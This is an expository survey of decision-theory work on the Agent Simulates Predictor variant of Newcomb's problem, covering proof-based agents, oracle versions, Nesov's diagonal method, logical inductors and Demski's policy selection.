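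"Short" means about as long as it takes to write down T, which for an ordinary number is about log T symbols. The proof of the lemma has two halves:

- *If PA proves that A()=1, then A()=1.* ZFC proves that PA is sound, so this takes only a few lines.
- *If A()=1, then PA proves it.* Someone could write out the whole run of A, listing the contents of its memory after every step, and PA can check that each entry follows from the one before. The written-out run is a PA proof that A()=1. ZFC doesn't have to produce this proof. It proves once, for all programs, that every finished run can be turned into a PA proof, and then applies the result to A.

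LaVictoire estimated that PA would need at most a constant multiple of T steps to trace the run. A commenter pointed out that the number of symbols, which is what matters when a program searches for proofs, grows faster than this. After *t* steps, A may have written on *t* memory cells, and listing them takes about *t* symbols. Over all T steps, this adds up to about T²/2 symbols, not counting the reasoning that connects one entry to the next. The commenter expected the true figure to be some power of T but had no proof.

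The lemma still holds after the correction, because it limits only the length of the ZFC proof. But the correction matters if the party using PA also has a limit on its search, because that limit would have to be at least on the order of T².

### Case 1: the agent trusts the predictor

In LaVictoire's first case, the agent searches all ZFC proofs of up to N symbols. Like Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm, it makes one pass for each payoff, from $1,001,000 down to $0, and two-boxes by default. The predictor searches PA proofs of any length until it proves what the agent does, then fills or empties the box accordingly.

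The agent's running time grows exponentially with N. Written out in full, such a number would have about N digits, but an expression like 10^N takes only about log N symbols. When N is large, the proofs that the lemma provides therefore fit easily within the agent's limit. The rest of the argument is as follows:

1. By the lemma, ZFC has short proofs that A()=1 if and only if PA proves that A()=1, and that A()=2 if and only if PA proves that A()=2.
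2. If A()=1, then PA proves this and does not prove that A()=2, so the predictor fills the box. ZFC therefore has a short proof of "if A()=1, then U()=$1,000,000".
3. If A()=2, the predictor leaves the box empty, so ZFC has a short proof of "if A()=2, then U()=$1,000".
4. On its first pass, the agent finds no proof that either action yields $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take that action, and ZFC could verify the run and prove that it did. ZFC would then prove that the payoff is $1,001,000 and also, from line 2 or line 3, that it is some other sum. This is impossible if ZFC is consistent.
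5. On its second pass, the agent finds no proof that two-boxing yields $1,000,000, for the same reason. It does find the proof in line 2, so it one-boxes.
6. The agent's run is finite, so PA proves that A()=1. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box.

The agent gets $1,000,000. The predictor may rely on a PA proof that records the agent's whole run, which is far too long for the agent to look for. But the agent can prove that PA is sound and hence that the forecast will be correct, whatever it is. Because the agent doesn't calculate the forecast, it can still connect each of its two actions with a different forecast.

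### Case 2: the agent simulates the predictor

The second case swaps the two searches. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols for a proof of what the agent does, and leaves the box empty if it finds none. The agent searches all PA proofs of any length, which requires a halting oracle, and again starts with the highest payoff.

Write Ω()=1 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and Ω()=2 if it leaves the box empty. The predictor's run now has a limit, so the lemma applies to the predictor:

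1. ZFC has short proofs that Ω()=1 if and only if PA proves that Ω()=1, and likewise for Ω()=2.
2. Suppose Ω()=1. Then PA proves that the box is full and that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so the agent finds a proof of that payoff on its first pass. It can't be acting on a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, because it would then one-box and get $1,000,000, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So A()=2.
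3. Suppose instead that Ω()=2. Then PA proves that the box is empty, that one-boxing yields $0 and that two-boxing yields $1,000. If PA also proved a higher payoff for either action, the agent would take that action and receive less than PA had proved. PA is sound, so it proves no such thing. The agent therefore reaches its third pass, and there it acts on a proof that two-boxing yields $1,000. So A()=2.
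4. ZFC can carry out all of this reasoning in a short proof. It shows that A()=2 without working out which forecast the predictor makes.
5. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Slepnev remarked that this case closely resembles his own model, and LaVictoire agreed.

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
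| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to N symbols | All PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to N symbols |
| Payoff the agent can prove for one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Payoff the agent can prove for two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Result | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 |

PA derives the $0 in the right-hand column from the predictor's run, which leaves the box empty, and not from a self-fulfilling proof that the agent will two-box. Playing "chicken with the universe" doesn't help, because that rule applies only when PA proves that the agent will not take some action. Slepnev presented the rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. He wrote in the comments that it gave a good account of problems with easy proofs of what each action yields, but he had no good account of even slightly "unfair" problems such as ASP.

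### The version with two levels of oracle

Both of LaVictoire's cases set a limited search against an unlimited one, and both require N to be large enough. Jessica Taylor had the idea for a version with no limits, and LaVictoire wrote it up. In that version, one party has a halting oracle and the other has a second-level oracle, which can tell whether a program halts even if that program consults a halting oracle.

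A halting oracle can also determine what a formal system proves. A program can list all the proofs in ZFC and stop when it reaches a proof of a given statement, so ZFC proves the statement exactly when this program stops. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* gives the reverse argument for PA, showing that an oracle for what PA proves can determine whether a program stops. If PA proves that the program stops, then it does, because PA is sound. If PA doesn't prove this, the program runs forever, because if it stopped, PA could prove that by tracing the run.

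The party with the second-level oracle reasons in PA+Π1, which is PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom. A Π1 statement says that every whole number has some property that a program can check for any single number. For example, "PA is consistent" is a Π1 statement because it means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. No program can list all the true Π1 statements, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem.

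The new lemma is that, for any statement φ that combines Π1 statements using "and", "or" and "not", ZFC proves that φ is true if and only if PA+Π1 proves φ. The "if" direction holds because ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound. For the "only if" direction, φ can be rewritten as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which joins Π1 statements and negations of Π1 statements with "and". If φ is true, at least one alternative is true. The Π1 statements in it are axioms of PA+Π1. Each negation in it means that some number lacks a property, which PA can prove by checking such a number. PA+Π1 therefore proves that alternative, and hence φ.

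A party with a halting oracle decides what to do by asking it a limited number of questions of the form "does ZFC prove this?". Each "no" answer is a Π1 statement and each "yes" is the negation of one, so the lemma applies to whatever this party does. LaVictoire's two cases then hold as before. An agent that uses ZFC and a halting oracle, facing a predictor that uses PA+Π1 and a second-level oracle, one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. If they swap systems and oracles, the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000.

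This version doesn't require estimates of proof length or depend on how compactly a running time can be written. Here, more computing power means exactly one extra level of oracle. ZFC is also stronger than the argument requires. LaVictoire notes that PA plus the principle that whatever PA proves is true could replace it, although one would then have to show that this system proves PA+Π1 sound. So the predictor can predict the agent's action with only modestly stronger axioms.

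The programs cannot be run because they use oracles. They also require ZFC to be sound, not merely consistent, just as Slepnev's own agent with a halting oracle requires PA to be sound.

### Is the agent right to two-box?

In Slepnev's model and in LaVictoire's second case, the agent's proof system cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent. A commenter on LaVictoire's post suggested that two-boxing might then be correct. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a predictor that used one would announce whichever forecast it proved first, regardless of what the agent was going to do. An agent that can't rule this out has no proof that the forecast depends on its choice.

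The same commenter still found the result worrying because PA proves "one-boxing yields $0" but not "one-boxing yields $1,000,000". PA might prove neither statement if the agent were merely unsure whether the forecast was reliable, and it might prove both if the proofs were spurious.

Adding the axiom that ZFC is consistent to the agent's PA would not change this. If the box is empty, the agent can still prove that one-boxing yields $0, because an extra axiom never removes a theorem. It also cannot prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it could, it would one-box and get nothing, making the theorem false, which is impossible when the axioms are true.

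The added axiom also makes the agent harder to predict. In case 2, the predictor relied on ZFC's proof that the agent's system is sound. ZFC can't prove this about a system that has "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, because ZFC would then be proving its own consistency. Unless the predictor finds some other proof of what the agent does, it leaves the box empty by default. The agent therefore loses because it calculates what is in the box before it compares its actions, not because of its ignorance about ZFC.

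### Proofs that take their own length into account

A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof above a certain length yields only $1,000. If proofs could use their own length as a premise, the agent and the predictor could both prove that long proofs lead to $1,000 or nothing, and the agent would choose a shorter proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000.

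Another participant replied that the agent cannot avoid finding the long proof, because it searches every proof up to its limit. An agent that found the proof but ignored it would get the million, so the harm comes from using the proof. Slepnev's agent, however, has no rule for ignoring a proof it has found.

Such a rule would have to specify which proofs to ignore, and filters designed for spurious proofs are unsuitable. One reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested rejecting a conditional if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove its premise or prove its conclusion outright. In ASP, this test would accept "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $0", because PA derives it from the contents of the box without proving that the agent will two-box or that it will get $0.

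Proof length is also a poor guide more generally. Slepnev replied to the reader that he could defeat the test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent that takes action 1 only if a search for a certain proof succeeds, and that gets nothing if its theory is inconsistent. If this agent takes action 1 and gets something, it follows in a few steps that its theory proves its own consistency and so, by Gödel's theorem, is inconsistent, which means the agent gets nothing after all. The statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing" therefore has a short proof, which depends on Gödel's theorem and not on what action 1 would cause.

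In 2012, Slepnev formalized the idea of controlling one's own reasoning for an easier version of the problem. In this version, the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished. The agent looks for proofs of the form "if A() is this action and A stops within this many steps, then U() is this payoff". It makes both premises true by choosing that action and stopping in time.

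The agent checks proofs in order of length and takes at most g(L) steps to cover those up to length L. In Slepnev's example, g(L) is doubly exponential. If the proof that the predictor will forecast the agent correctly has length L, the agent one-boxes in time whenever N is greater than g(L). It therefore succeeds when N is enormous but easy to describe, such as a number defined by three nested exponentials.

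The method fails when N is a large random number. The predictor's code has to contain N, so it is more than log N bits long, and any proof about the predictor has to quote that code. Searching all proofs of that length takes more than N steps, so the agent misses the deadline. A halting oracle would remove this problem because its answers take no time. Even then, the method handles only problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent returns and how long it runs. In ASP, the payoff depends on what the predictor can prove about the agent, which may be hard to reason about even if it finishes quickly.

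A different proposal changed the predictor so that it looks only for a proof of one-boxing and fills the box only if it finds one. Slepnev thought that a UDT agent would still two-box unless it also searched in one direction only, for example by one-boxing if and only if it proved that the predictor would fill the box. A form of Löb's theorem, which concerns statements about their own provability, shows that two programs of this kind can each find the proof they need if their search limits are large enough. But this agent no longer compares payoffs, so if the box were always full, it would give up the $1,000 and gain nothing in return.

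### Nesov's diagonal method

Another approach is to prevent the agent from proving the forecast before it acts. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, used what he called a diagonal step, in which a program looks for a prediction and then does the opposite. The name comes from the standard proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. The "playing chicken with the universe" rule applies the same step to the agent's predictions about itself.

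Nesov first showed how an agent without an oracle could use this step to avoid spurious proofs in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the genuine proofs, that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, are each at most L symbols long. If there were an equally short proof that one-boxing yields $0, the agent could combine it with the genuine proof about one-boxing to prove, in slightly more than 2L symbols, that it does not one-box. The agent therefore first checks all proofs up to that length, and if it finds one that it will or will not take some action, it does the opposite. If the proof system is sound, no such spurious proof exists, as with the unlimited version of the rule.

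One reader objected that the length of this initial check is part of the agent's code, so extending the check could lengthen the genuine proofs too. Nesov accepted that this could happen for some agents. The method works only if L is still an upper limit on the length of the genuine proofs after the designer sets the check to cover slightly more than 2L.

To solve ASP, Nesov directed the diagonal step at the predictor. The predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, and forecasts two-boxing if it fails. The agent runs its own proof search for M steps, and two-boxes if it proves in that time that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. But the predictor forecasts one-boxing only after proving that the agent one-boxes, so the agent's response would make that theorem false. If the predictor's system is sound, the agent therefore never proves within M steps that the forecast is one-boxing.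 It may still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and it needs this conditional to choose one box.

Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply forecast two-boxing. Nesov answered that the predictor may be able to forecast one-boxing only conditionally, but Dai said that he and Slepnev didn't understand this. Dai pointed out that if the predictor outputs "one-box", a record of its run proves that it does, and an agent that searches far enough must find that proof. Nesov replied that the agent doesn't search that far, because M is very small compared with what the agent could do, and the agent finds the conditional early, acts on it and stops. Stopping early might also make the agent simple enough for the predictor to understand.

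A suitable M appears possible. A predictor that checks all proofs of up to N symbols takes a number of steps exponential in N. A proof that only has to mention N can be a small multiple of log N symbols long, and the agent can search all proofs of that length in a number of steps polynomial in N. If the conditional has a proof that short, the agent could find it long before it could have simulated the predictor. This doesn't show that such a proof exists, or that the predictor can prove that the agent one-boxes.

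Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose behavior it should avoid predicting. Nesov replied that he had collected several uses of one trick and was not proposing a complete decision algorithm. He speculated that an agent should perhaps make every kind of event impossible to predict outright but possible to predict given the agent's own action. He thought this might be what it means to gain control over an event.

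Nesov did not formally prove that the agent and predictor would both one-box, and he listed this as an open problem. His method also requires the agent to choose a value of M before it starts searching. M must be large enough for the agent to find the conditional but small enough that the agent doesn't work out the predictor's forecast.

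## Why not updating on observations is not enough

Dai pointed out that a UDT agent doesn't update on what it observes but still updates on what it calculates. It would therefore need some way to avoid working out the forecast, which Nesov's diagonal method tries to provide.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program may still be unsure of its output for either of two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they didn't see, in which case their uncertainty is empirical and only an observation can remove it. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and they haven't worked it out. This uncertainty is logical, and more thinking can resolve it because the answer already follows from what they know.

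An agent is empirically updateless if it chooses its policy from a state of knowledge that precedes its observations. It is logically updateless if that state also precedes certain calculations. UDT 1.1 is updateless only in the empirical sense.

### Before and after the calculation

Suppose that the agent has not yet run the predictor's program and thinks that the forecast is 95% likely to be right, whichever action it takes. It then values its actions as follows:

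- One-boxing: 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $0 = $950,000
- Two-boxing: 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

At this point the agent would one-box. Then it runs the program.

| What the agent knows | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast not yet computed | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| Box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

To see which probability changed, suppose the agent also began by thinking itself equally likely to take either action. Its beliefs then fill four cells:

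| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Agent two-boxes | 2.5% | 47.5% |

Conditioning on an action means keeping one row and scaling its probabilities to sum to 100%. A full box is then 95% likely in the top row and 5% likely in the bottom row. The 90-percentage-point difference is worth $900,000 in expectation, far more than the $1,000 in the transparent box.

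If the agent computes that the box is empty, it deletes the "full" column. Each row then has one entry left, which the agent scales up to 100%. The overall probability of a full box falls from 50% to 0. The two conditional probabilities also fall to 0, from 95% and 5%, so the gap between them disappears and only the $1,000 affects the choice.

The agent still thinks the forecast is 95% likely to be right, because two-boxing has 95% of the probability in the remaining column. But this is now a belief about what the agent itself will do, so it doesn't help the agent decide what to do.

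An agent that only strongly suspects what the forecast is would still one-box, because the gap closes only when the agent is almost certain. Suppose it stops partway through the calculation, with evidence that bears only on the forecast and favors an empty box by *k* to 1. The odds of a full box are then 19 to *k* if it one-boxes and 1 to 19*k* if it two-boxes. One-boxing remains the better choice as long as the two probabilities of a full box differ by more than 0.1 percentage points, which holds until *k* is about 18,900. By then the agent is 99.995% sure that the box is empty. The threshold is the same for evidence that the box is full.

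### Should the agent disregard its calculations too?

An obvious repair is for the agent not to update on its calculations either. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Slepnev 2012) examines this idea using a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with the millionth digit of π, a version prompted by a problem of Dai's. An even digit counts as heads, so Omega asks for the $100, and an odd digit counts as tails, so Omega may pay the $10,000. The agent can calculate the digit by the time Omega asks, but its designer had to choose its algorithm before knowing the digit.

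Slepnev argues for paying by imagining an AI that can't calculate the digit and has to write a program to face Omega in its place. The AI receives the program's winnings and only has to decide whether the program pays. Choosing "pay" amounts to betting $100 against $10,000 that the digit is odd. If odd and even seem equally likely to the AI, this is a good bet, so it writes a program that pays, even though the digit may be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

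To act as it would want its successor to act, the AI needs what Slepnev called a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it uses to choose policies, whatever it later proves. Slepnev found this startling, because the AI would keep accepting bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. He and Paul Christiano still worked on such a design at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in 2013. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (Demski, 2016) gives the name of their algorithm as UDT 1.5.

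One commenter on Slepnev's post objected that mathematical discoveries differ from observations. From an observation, the agent learns where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, so it can evaluate a policy once, over the whole collection. A mathematical discovery changes what the agent believes those worlds contain, so the same policy can look good before the discovery and bad after it. UDT doesn't specify which evaluation to follow, and the commenter leaned towards not paying. Another commenter saw no reason to treat the two differently, arguing that if a safe holds some ordinary fact and finding the combination requires solving a mathematical problem, not knowing the fact feels just like not knowing the solution.

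The worry about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 is much weaker in ASP. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski (2018) sorts problems by who benefits when the agent reasons from an earlier state of knowledge. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays gets nothing, while the benefit goes to a possible self that it no longer believes in. Whether the policy is worthwhile therefore depends entirely on the prior. Demski calls such cases "mixed-upside". ASP is "all-upside" because the agent that reasons this way gets the million itself. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is all-upside too, so this distinction is separate from the one between observing and calculating.

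| How the agent learns the fact | The agent itself gains | Another possible self gains |
|---|---|---|
| By observing | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Counterfactual mugging with a coin |
| By calculating | ASP | Counterfactual mugging with a digit of π |

A commenter thought that in ASP, too, the benefit goes to a different possible self, since the self that has computed "empty" can't get the million. The difference, on this view, is that the self asked to pay Omega exists whether or not it pays, whereas an agent that foreseeably one-boxes in ASP never finds itself with an empty box. ASP is still the easier case, because the agent gives up $1,000 and gets $1,000,000 in the only world there is, so it doesn't have to weigh one world against another. Demski says that in all-upside cases the agent only has to recognize the better strategy, but he adds that he doesn't know how to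 make this fit well with existing theories of logical uncertainty.

### Logical omniscience

An agent that wants only to maximize expected value according to its prior should be updateless. Soto (2024) grants this in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, though he is otherwise critical of the idea. For a logically updateless agent, the prior is hard to find, because standard probability theory doesn't allow the beliefs the agent held before its calculation.

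In the standard theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because this is a mathematical truth, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain that the digit is a 7, without having calculated anything. This requirement is called logical omniscience. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, had recognized the problem by 1950.

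In ASP, the agent knows the predictor's program and all of its input. If the program returns "two-box", this is a theorem, and a perfect Bayesian gives it probability 1 before running anything. The Bayesian also knows its own code, so it is certain of its own action. One of the four cells in the table of beliefs therefore holds 100%, and the others hold 0%. The row for the action the agent won't take contains only zeros, so conditioning on that action requires dividing by zero, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes, and such an agent can't produce the $950,000 estimate.

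One traditional argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is sure to lose. By this standard, a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the customer hasn't proved can take the customer's money, so only the logically omniscient are safe. Ian Hacking and others proposed applying the rule about implication only once the reasoner has proved the implication. This permits any figure, including the agent's 95%.

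### How a logical inductor works

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial solution. They keep the idea of a bookmaker but limit how much the bookmaker can compute. Their construction has these parts:

1. *A list of theorems.* A slow process proves statements one after another. On day *n*, for example, the list might hold everything that PA can prove in at most *n* characters.
2. *Prices.* Each day the reasoner names a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50%.
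3. *Traders.* A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It has more time each day, but its running time may grow only as a polynomial in *n*. Its orders must also vary smoothly with the prices.
4. *Exploitation.* The theorems proved so far leave various possibilities open, and each possibility puts a value on what the trader holds. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit.

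A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit it by buying one share a day. Once the statement appeared on the list, each new share would earn a profit of 50 cents, so the trader would gain an unlimited amount while risking only a limited sum.

The smoothness condition deals with statements about the prices themselves. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance the orders. If the trader's orders must vary smoothly with the price, there is a price between buying and selling at which it does neither, and that price balances the orders.

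Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. Each day it combines the orders of a growing collection of traders and looks for prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing. The prices improve as the program runs, often before the statements being priced are proved or disproved. Suppose a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. By day *n*, the inductor learns to give a high probability to the output on the *n*th input being 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program on that input would take far longer. If no quick method predicts the digits of π, the inductor learns to give each statement "the *n*th digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

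An inductor can therefore be unsure of the forecast in ASP, as the argument requires. But not running the predictor doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay unsure. An inductor that faced a long series of ever slower predictors, all forecasting two-boxing, would learn the pattern and become nearly certain of each new forecast before it could finish the calculation.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show that inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. In ASP, the agent's later beliefs about the forecast are more accurate, but acting on them costs the agent the million.

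### What holds for early beliefs

Nearly all the theorems about logical inductors describe what happens eventually and guarantee nothing about the prices on any particular day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a finite number of bad days.

No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could take any theorem of PA and any margin of error and name a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the statement's price is ever outside a margin after the day named for it. If the statement is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1 and is eventually outside some margin after the named day.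 But no program can decide which statements PA proves, so the supposed program can't exist.

The agent in ASP also needs conditional probabilities, which an inductor computes from prices. The probability that the box is full if the agent one-boxes is the price of "the agent one-boxes and the box is full" divided by the price of "the agent one-boxes". Early on, the inductor may not have learned how "and" works for these statements. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the combined statement costs 12 cents and the single one costs 1 cent, which gives a conditional probability of 1,200%. They cap such values at 100%.

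The 95% in the worked example was therefore an assumption about the agent's early beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs may not satisfy it. An agent that acts on early beliefs might one-box in ASP, or its beliefs might still be too poor to favor either action. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) reports a growing suspicion that no agent can be fully updateless, after its author and Demski discussed what a close relative of the logical inductor would do when Omega's coin is a mathematical constant.

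### Why the final beliefs favor two-boxing

The longer the inductor runs, the closer its prices get to final values that obey all the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable statement at $0. An agent that uses these final beliefs avoids relying on early ones, which may be unreliable, but it two-boxes.

Suppose the agent occasionally lets a random device choose its action, so that mathematics alone doesn't determine what it does. Suppose also that the predictor forecasts what the agent does when it isn't using the device. P∞ denotes the final prices.

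1. The forecast follows from the predictor's code, so it is a theorem. Say the forecast is "two-box". Then P∞(empty) = 1.
2. The inductor can't refute "the agent one-boxes". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final price of a statement that can't be refuted is above zero, so P∞(one-box) > 0.
3. Since the box is certainly empty, P∞(one-box and empty) = P∞(one-box). Dividing by P∞(one-box) gives a probability of 1 that the box is empty if the agent one-boxes.
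4. One-boxing is therefore worth $0 and two-boxing is worth $1,000.

If the forecast were "one-box", the same steps would again show that two-boxing yields $1,000 more, so a predictor that can work this out leaves the box empty.

This happens after a finite time. Suppose the inductor's probability that the agent one-boxes settles at 1%, and its probability that the box is full falls below 0.001%. If by then it assigns "the agent one-boxes and the box is full" no more probability than "the box is full", the probability of a full box given one-boxing is less than 0.1%. The expected value of one-boxing is then less than $1,000, while two-boxing guarantees at least $1,000.

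Without the random device, the agent's action is provable too. If it two-boxes, "the agent one-boxes" has a final price of zero, so calculating probabilities given one-boxing means dividing zero by zero. Garrabrant and colleagues set the answer to 1 in such cases, for convenience in their proofs. Given one-boxing, the box is 100% likely to be full and also 100% likely to be empty, so the agent has no basis for a choice.

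### Supposing that a calculation had come out differently

An agent that has computed the forecast might still ask what the predictor's program would have returned if the agent were going to one-box. The program and its input are fixed, so the agent is asking what would follow if a calculation had a result it can't have. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles.

People seem able to reason about some counterfactuals whose premises are mathematically false. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. If it were true, much of the encryption on the internet would fail, and saying so would still seem sensible after a proof that P ≠ NP. Similarly, a mathematician in 1993 could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. After the theorem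 was proved in 1994, every other consequence became equally valid in formal logic, since anything follows from a falsehood.

To use such a supposition in ASP, the agent has to know which other mathematical facts would change along with its action. If the predictor runs the agent's own code, its forecast clearly would change. But the predictor in ASP may instead reach "two-box" through a thousand lines of valid reasoning about the agent. If the agent one-boxed, at least one of those lines would have to be wrong, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty about any party that relies on an imperfect model of the agent, and know of no formal method that resolves it.

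In the discussion of Slepnev's 2012 post, one participant suggested trusting whichever conditional has the shorter proof. Another asked why an agent should lose money merely because the digit in Omega's question had a very short proof of its own.

Logical inductors avoid part of the difficulty while they are still unsure. Until the list of theorems rules out a statement, the inductor must treat it as possibly true. Garrabrant and colleagues expect its beliefs about what would follow from the statement to be reasonable if the refutation takes a long time to appear, but they have not proved this. In ASP, an agent that hasn't yet worked out the forecast can ask, without supposing anything it knows to be impossible, how likely the box is to be full if it one-boxes.

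An agent can be too weak to calculate something and still lack a good picture of the alternatives. A commenter on Demski's post showed this with a proof-based agent in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a mathematical coin. The agent searches short proofs, the predictor searches medium-length ones, and only a long proof settles the coin. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. It can't rule out that the coin has a medium-length proof, in which case the predictor would reward every agent, including those that refuse. To rule this out, it would have to prove that the coin is hard, which it can't do with short proofs. The reply was that a logical inductor doesn't need a proof here, since it could guess from experience that a coin of this kind is hard.

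## Policy selection: deciding how to decide before thinking long

If an agent's early beliefs favor one-boxing and its later beliefs favor two-boxing, it could make its choice early. Alex Mennen, who writes on LessWrong, built an algorithm for ASP on this idea. His agent has a "logical uncertainty engine", which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements the agent has neither proved nor refuted. The agent uses these probabilities to estimate its payoff given each action, and it can commit to an action before it has finished simulating the predictor. Early on, it still expects a full box if it one-boxes, so it commits to one-boxing. If it commits soon enough, the predictor can simulate everything that led to the commitment and so predicts one-boxing.

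Mennen offered this as the simplest algorithm that wins for good reasons, not as a general theory. A commenter then proposed a harder version, in which the agent gets nothing unless it submits a correct simulation of the predictor along with its choice. The agent can't prove that any complete answer earns more than zero until it has run the simulation, and by then it knows the forecast. Mennen replied that the agent would have to split its answer into parts and choose the boxes first, which requires some way of deciding which splits to consider. It might also have to prove that it would later submit the right simulation, which it could make easier by leaving the simulation to a simple subroutine.

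Mennen had no good answer to the commenter's other variant, in which the description of the problem is encrypted and the finished simulation is the key. The agent therefore learns the forecast before it learns the rules.

Another objection applies to the original problem. Suppose the predictor reasons from stronger axioms than the agent and would fill the box if those axioms were inconsistent, because it could then prove that the agent one-boxes no matter what the agent actually did. The agent expects to one-box and expects the predictor to prove it. When the agent considers two-boxing, it must assume either that it has made a mistake or that the predictor has proved something false from its axioms. The more the agent trusts itself, the more it favors the second explanation, under which the box is full.

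Let *s* be the probability that the axioms are inconsistent, given that the agent two-boxes. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × *s*, which is more than $1,000,000 when *s* is above 99.9%. An agent might put the chance of inconsistency at one in a million and the chance of its own mistake at one in ten billion. Inconsistency is 10,000 times as likely as a mistake, so *s* is about 99.99% and two-boxing looks worth about $1,000,900. The agent two-boxes, even though it was almost sure the axioms were consistent and it would one-box.

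Mennen accepted the objection and came to think it was more serious than he had first assumed. His algorithm seemed to behave sensibly only if the agent did not trust itself too much, but an agent that makes a series of decisions has to rely on its later self. He wanted to replace the conditional estimates with counterfactual ones, but he couldn't say what those would be.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

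Mennen's agent stops thinking once it commits. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposed an agent that commits early to a program and then keeps thinking. The program determines how the agent will use what it works out later. Demski had outlined the idea in an earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*.

The agent uses a logical inductor, which sets prices for mathematical statements and improves them day by day. Let *n* be the day on which the agent has to act, and let *f* be a function that grows much more slowly than *n*, such as log *n*. The agent proceeds as follows:

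1. Run the inductor to day *m* = *f*(*n*).
2. List the available policies. Each is a program that takes the inductor's prices on day *n* and returns an action.
3. On most occasions, choose the policy *p* with the highest value of E*m*[U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and policy(*x*) = *p*]. On a small share of occasions, choose a policy at random instead.
4. Run the inductor on to day *n*, give its prices to the chosen policy, and take the action that the policy returns.

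The expression in step 3 is the agent's expected payoff from choosing *p*, according to the prices on day *m*. It refers to some day *x* with *f*(*x*) = *m* rather than to *n* itself, because *n* may be too long for the early inductor to handle. If *f*(*n*) is the logarithm to base 10 and *m* is 1,000, then *n* has about a thousand digits while *m* has only four, and the market may not yet trade statements that contain *n*. Demski lets the traders run in exponential time, which makes the day-*m* prices reliable for statements whose length is close to the number of digits in *m*. The policy can use the actual *n* later.

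The simplest policies return "one-box" or "two-box" whatever the prices are. Another policy compares the expected payoffs on day *n* and takes the better action, as an agent without an early stage would. The early inductor can therefore defer the decision to day *n* by selecting this policy whenever that looks best. In most of the cases Demski considered, the useful policies are short programs that rely on the inductor for the difficult reasoning.

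Paul Christiano asked what policy selection added to UDT 2, Dai's theory of an agent that decides how long to think. Demski answered that policy selection has an exact definition, which UDT 2 lacks, and that it is mostly rather than fully updateless, with *f* setting the degree. He knew of no problem that policy selection would get right and UDT 2 would get wrong.

### Exploration and the list of policies

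Without the random choices in step 3, the agent might never correct a false belief about an action it doesn't take. An occasional random choice gives it evidence about every policy.

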